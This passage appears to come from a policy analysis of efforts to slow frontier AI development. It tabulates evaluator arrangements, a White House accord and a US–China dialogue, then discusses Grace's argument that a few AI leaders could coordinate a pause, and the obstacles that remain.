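| Step | Status | Who can check it | Penalty | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | In place | METR, subject to redactions | Bad publicity | Other developers |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Promised | Depends on the terms | None announced | Other developers |
| White House accord | Signed, first deadlines ahead | Auditors the companies hire | None in law | Non-signatories, including Chinese developers |
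| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Announced by Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | None | Other developers |
| US–China dialogue | Announced by the US government | No limits to check | None | Other states |

Outsiders lose nothing by staying out of any of these.

### Whether a few leaders could settle it

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordinating a pause is as hard as people assume. She notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and that they are rich, capable and well connected. She suggests that if they decided together to pause, they might be able to win over the other people they needed and work out how to police it. She also questions whether China's leader is really beyond reason or incentives, and whether the four have nothing he wants.

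Events since she wrote in April partly support her argument. Within days of Amodei's September essay, several of these rivals said publicly that development should slow, and Altman promised to match the evaluators, so a lack of effort had evidently been part of the problem.

Anthropic took about five weeks to turn its promise into an arrangement with METR, an organisation it had already worked with, and the two sides had to settle what METR could publish. A pause would require similar terms among several companies that don't trust one another. On 30 November, Amodei and Altman were still proposing different limits. The four men don't control Meta or the Chinese developers, and the US president has resisted a slowdown. If they met privately and agreed to one, they would give an antitrust plaintiff evidence of an agreement, so they would probably need the government's consent first.
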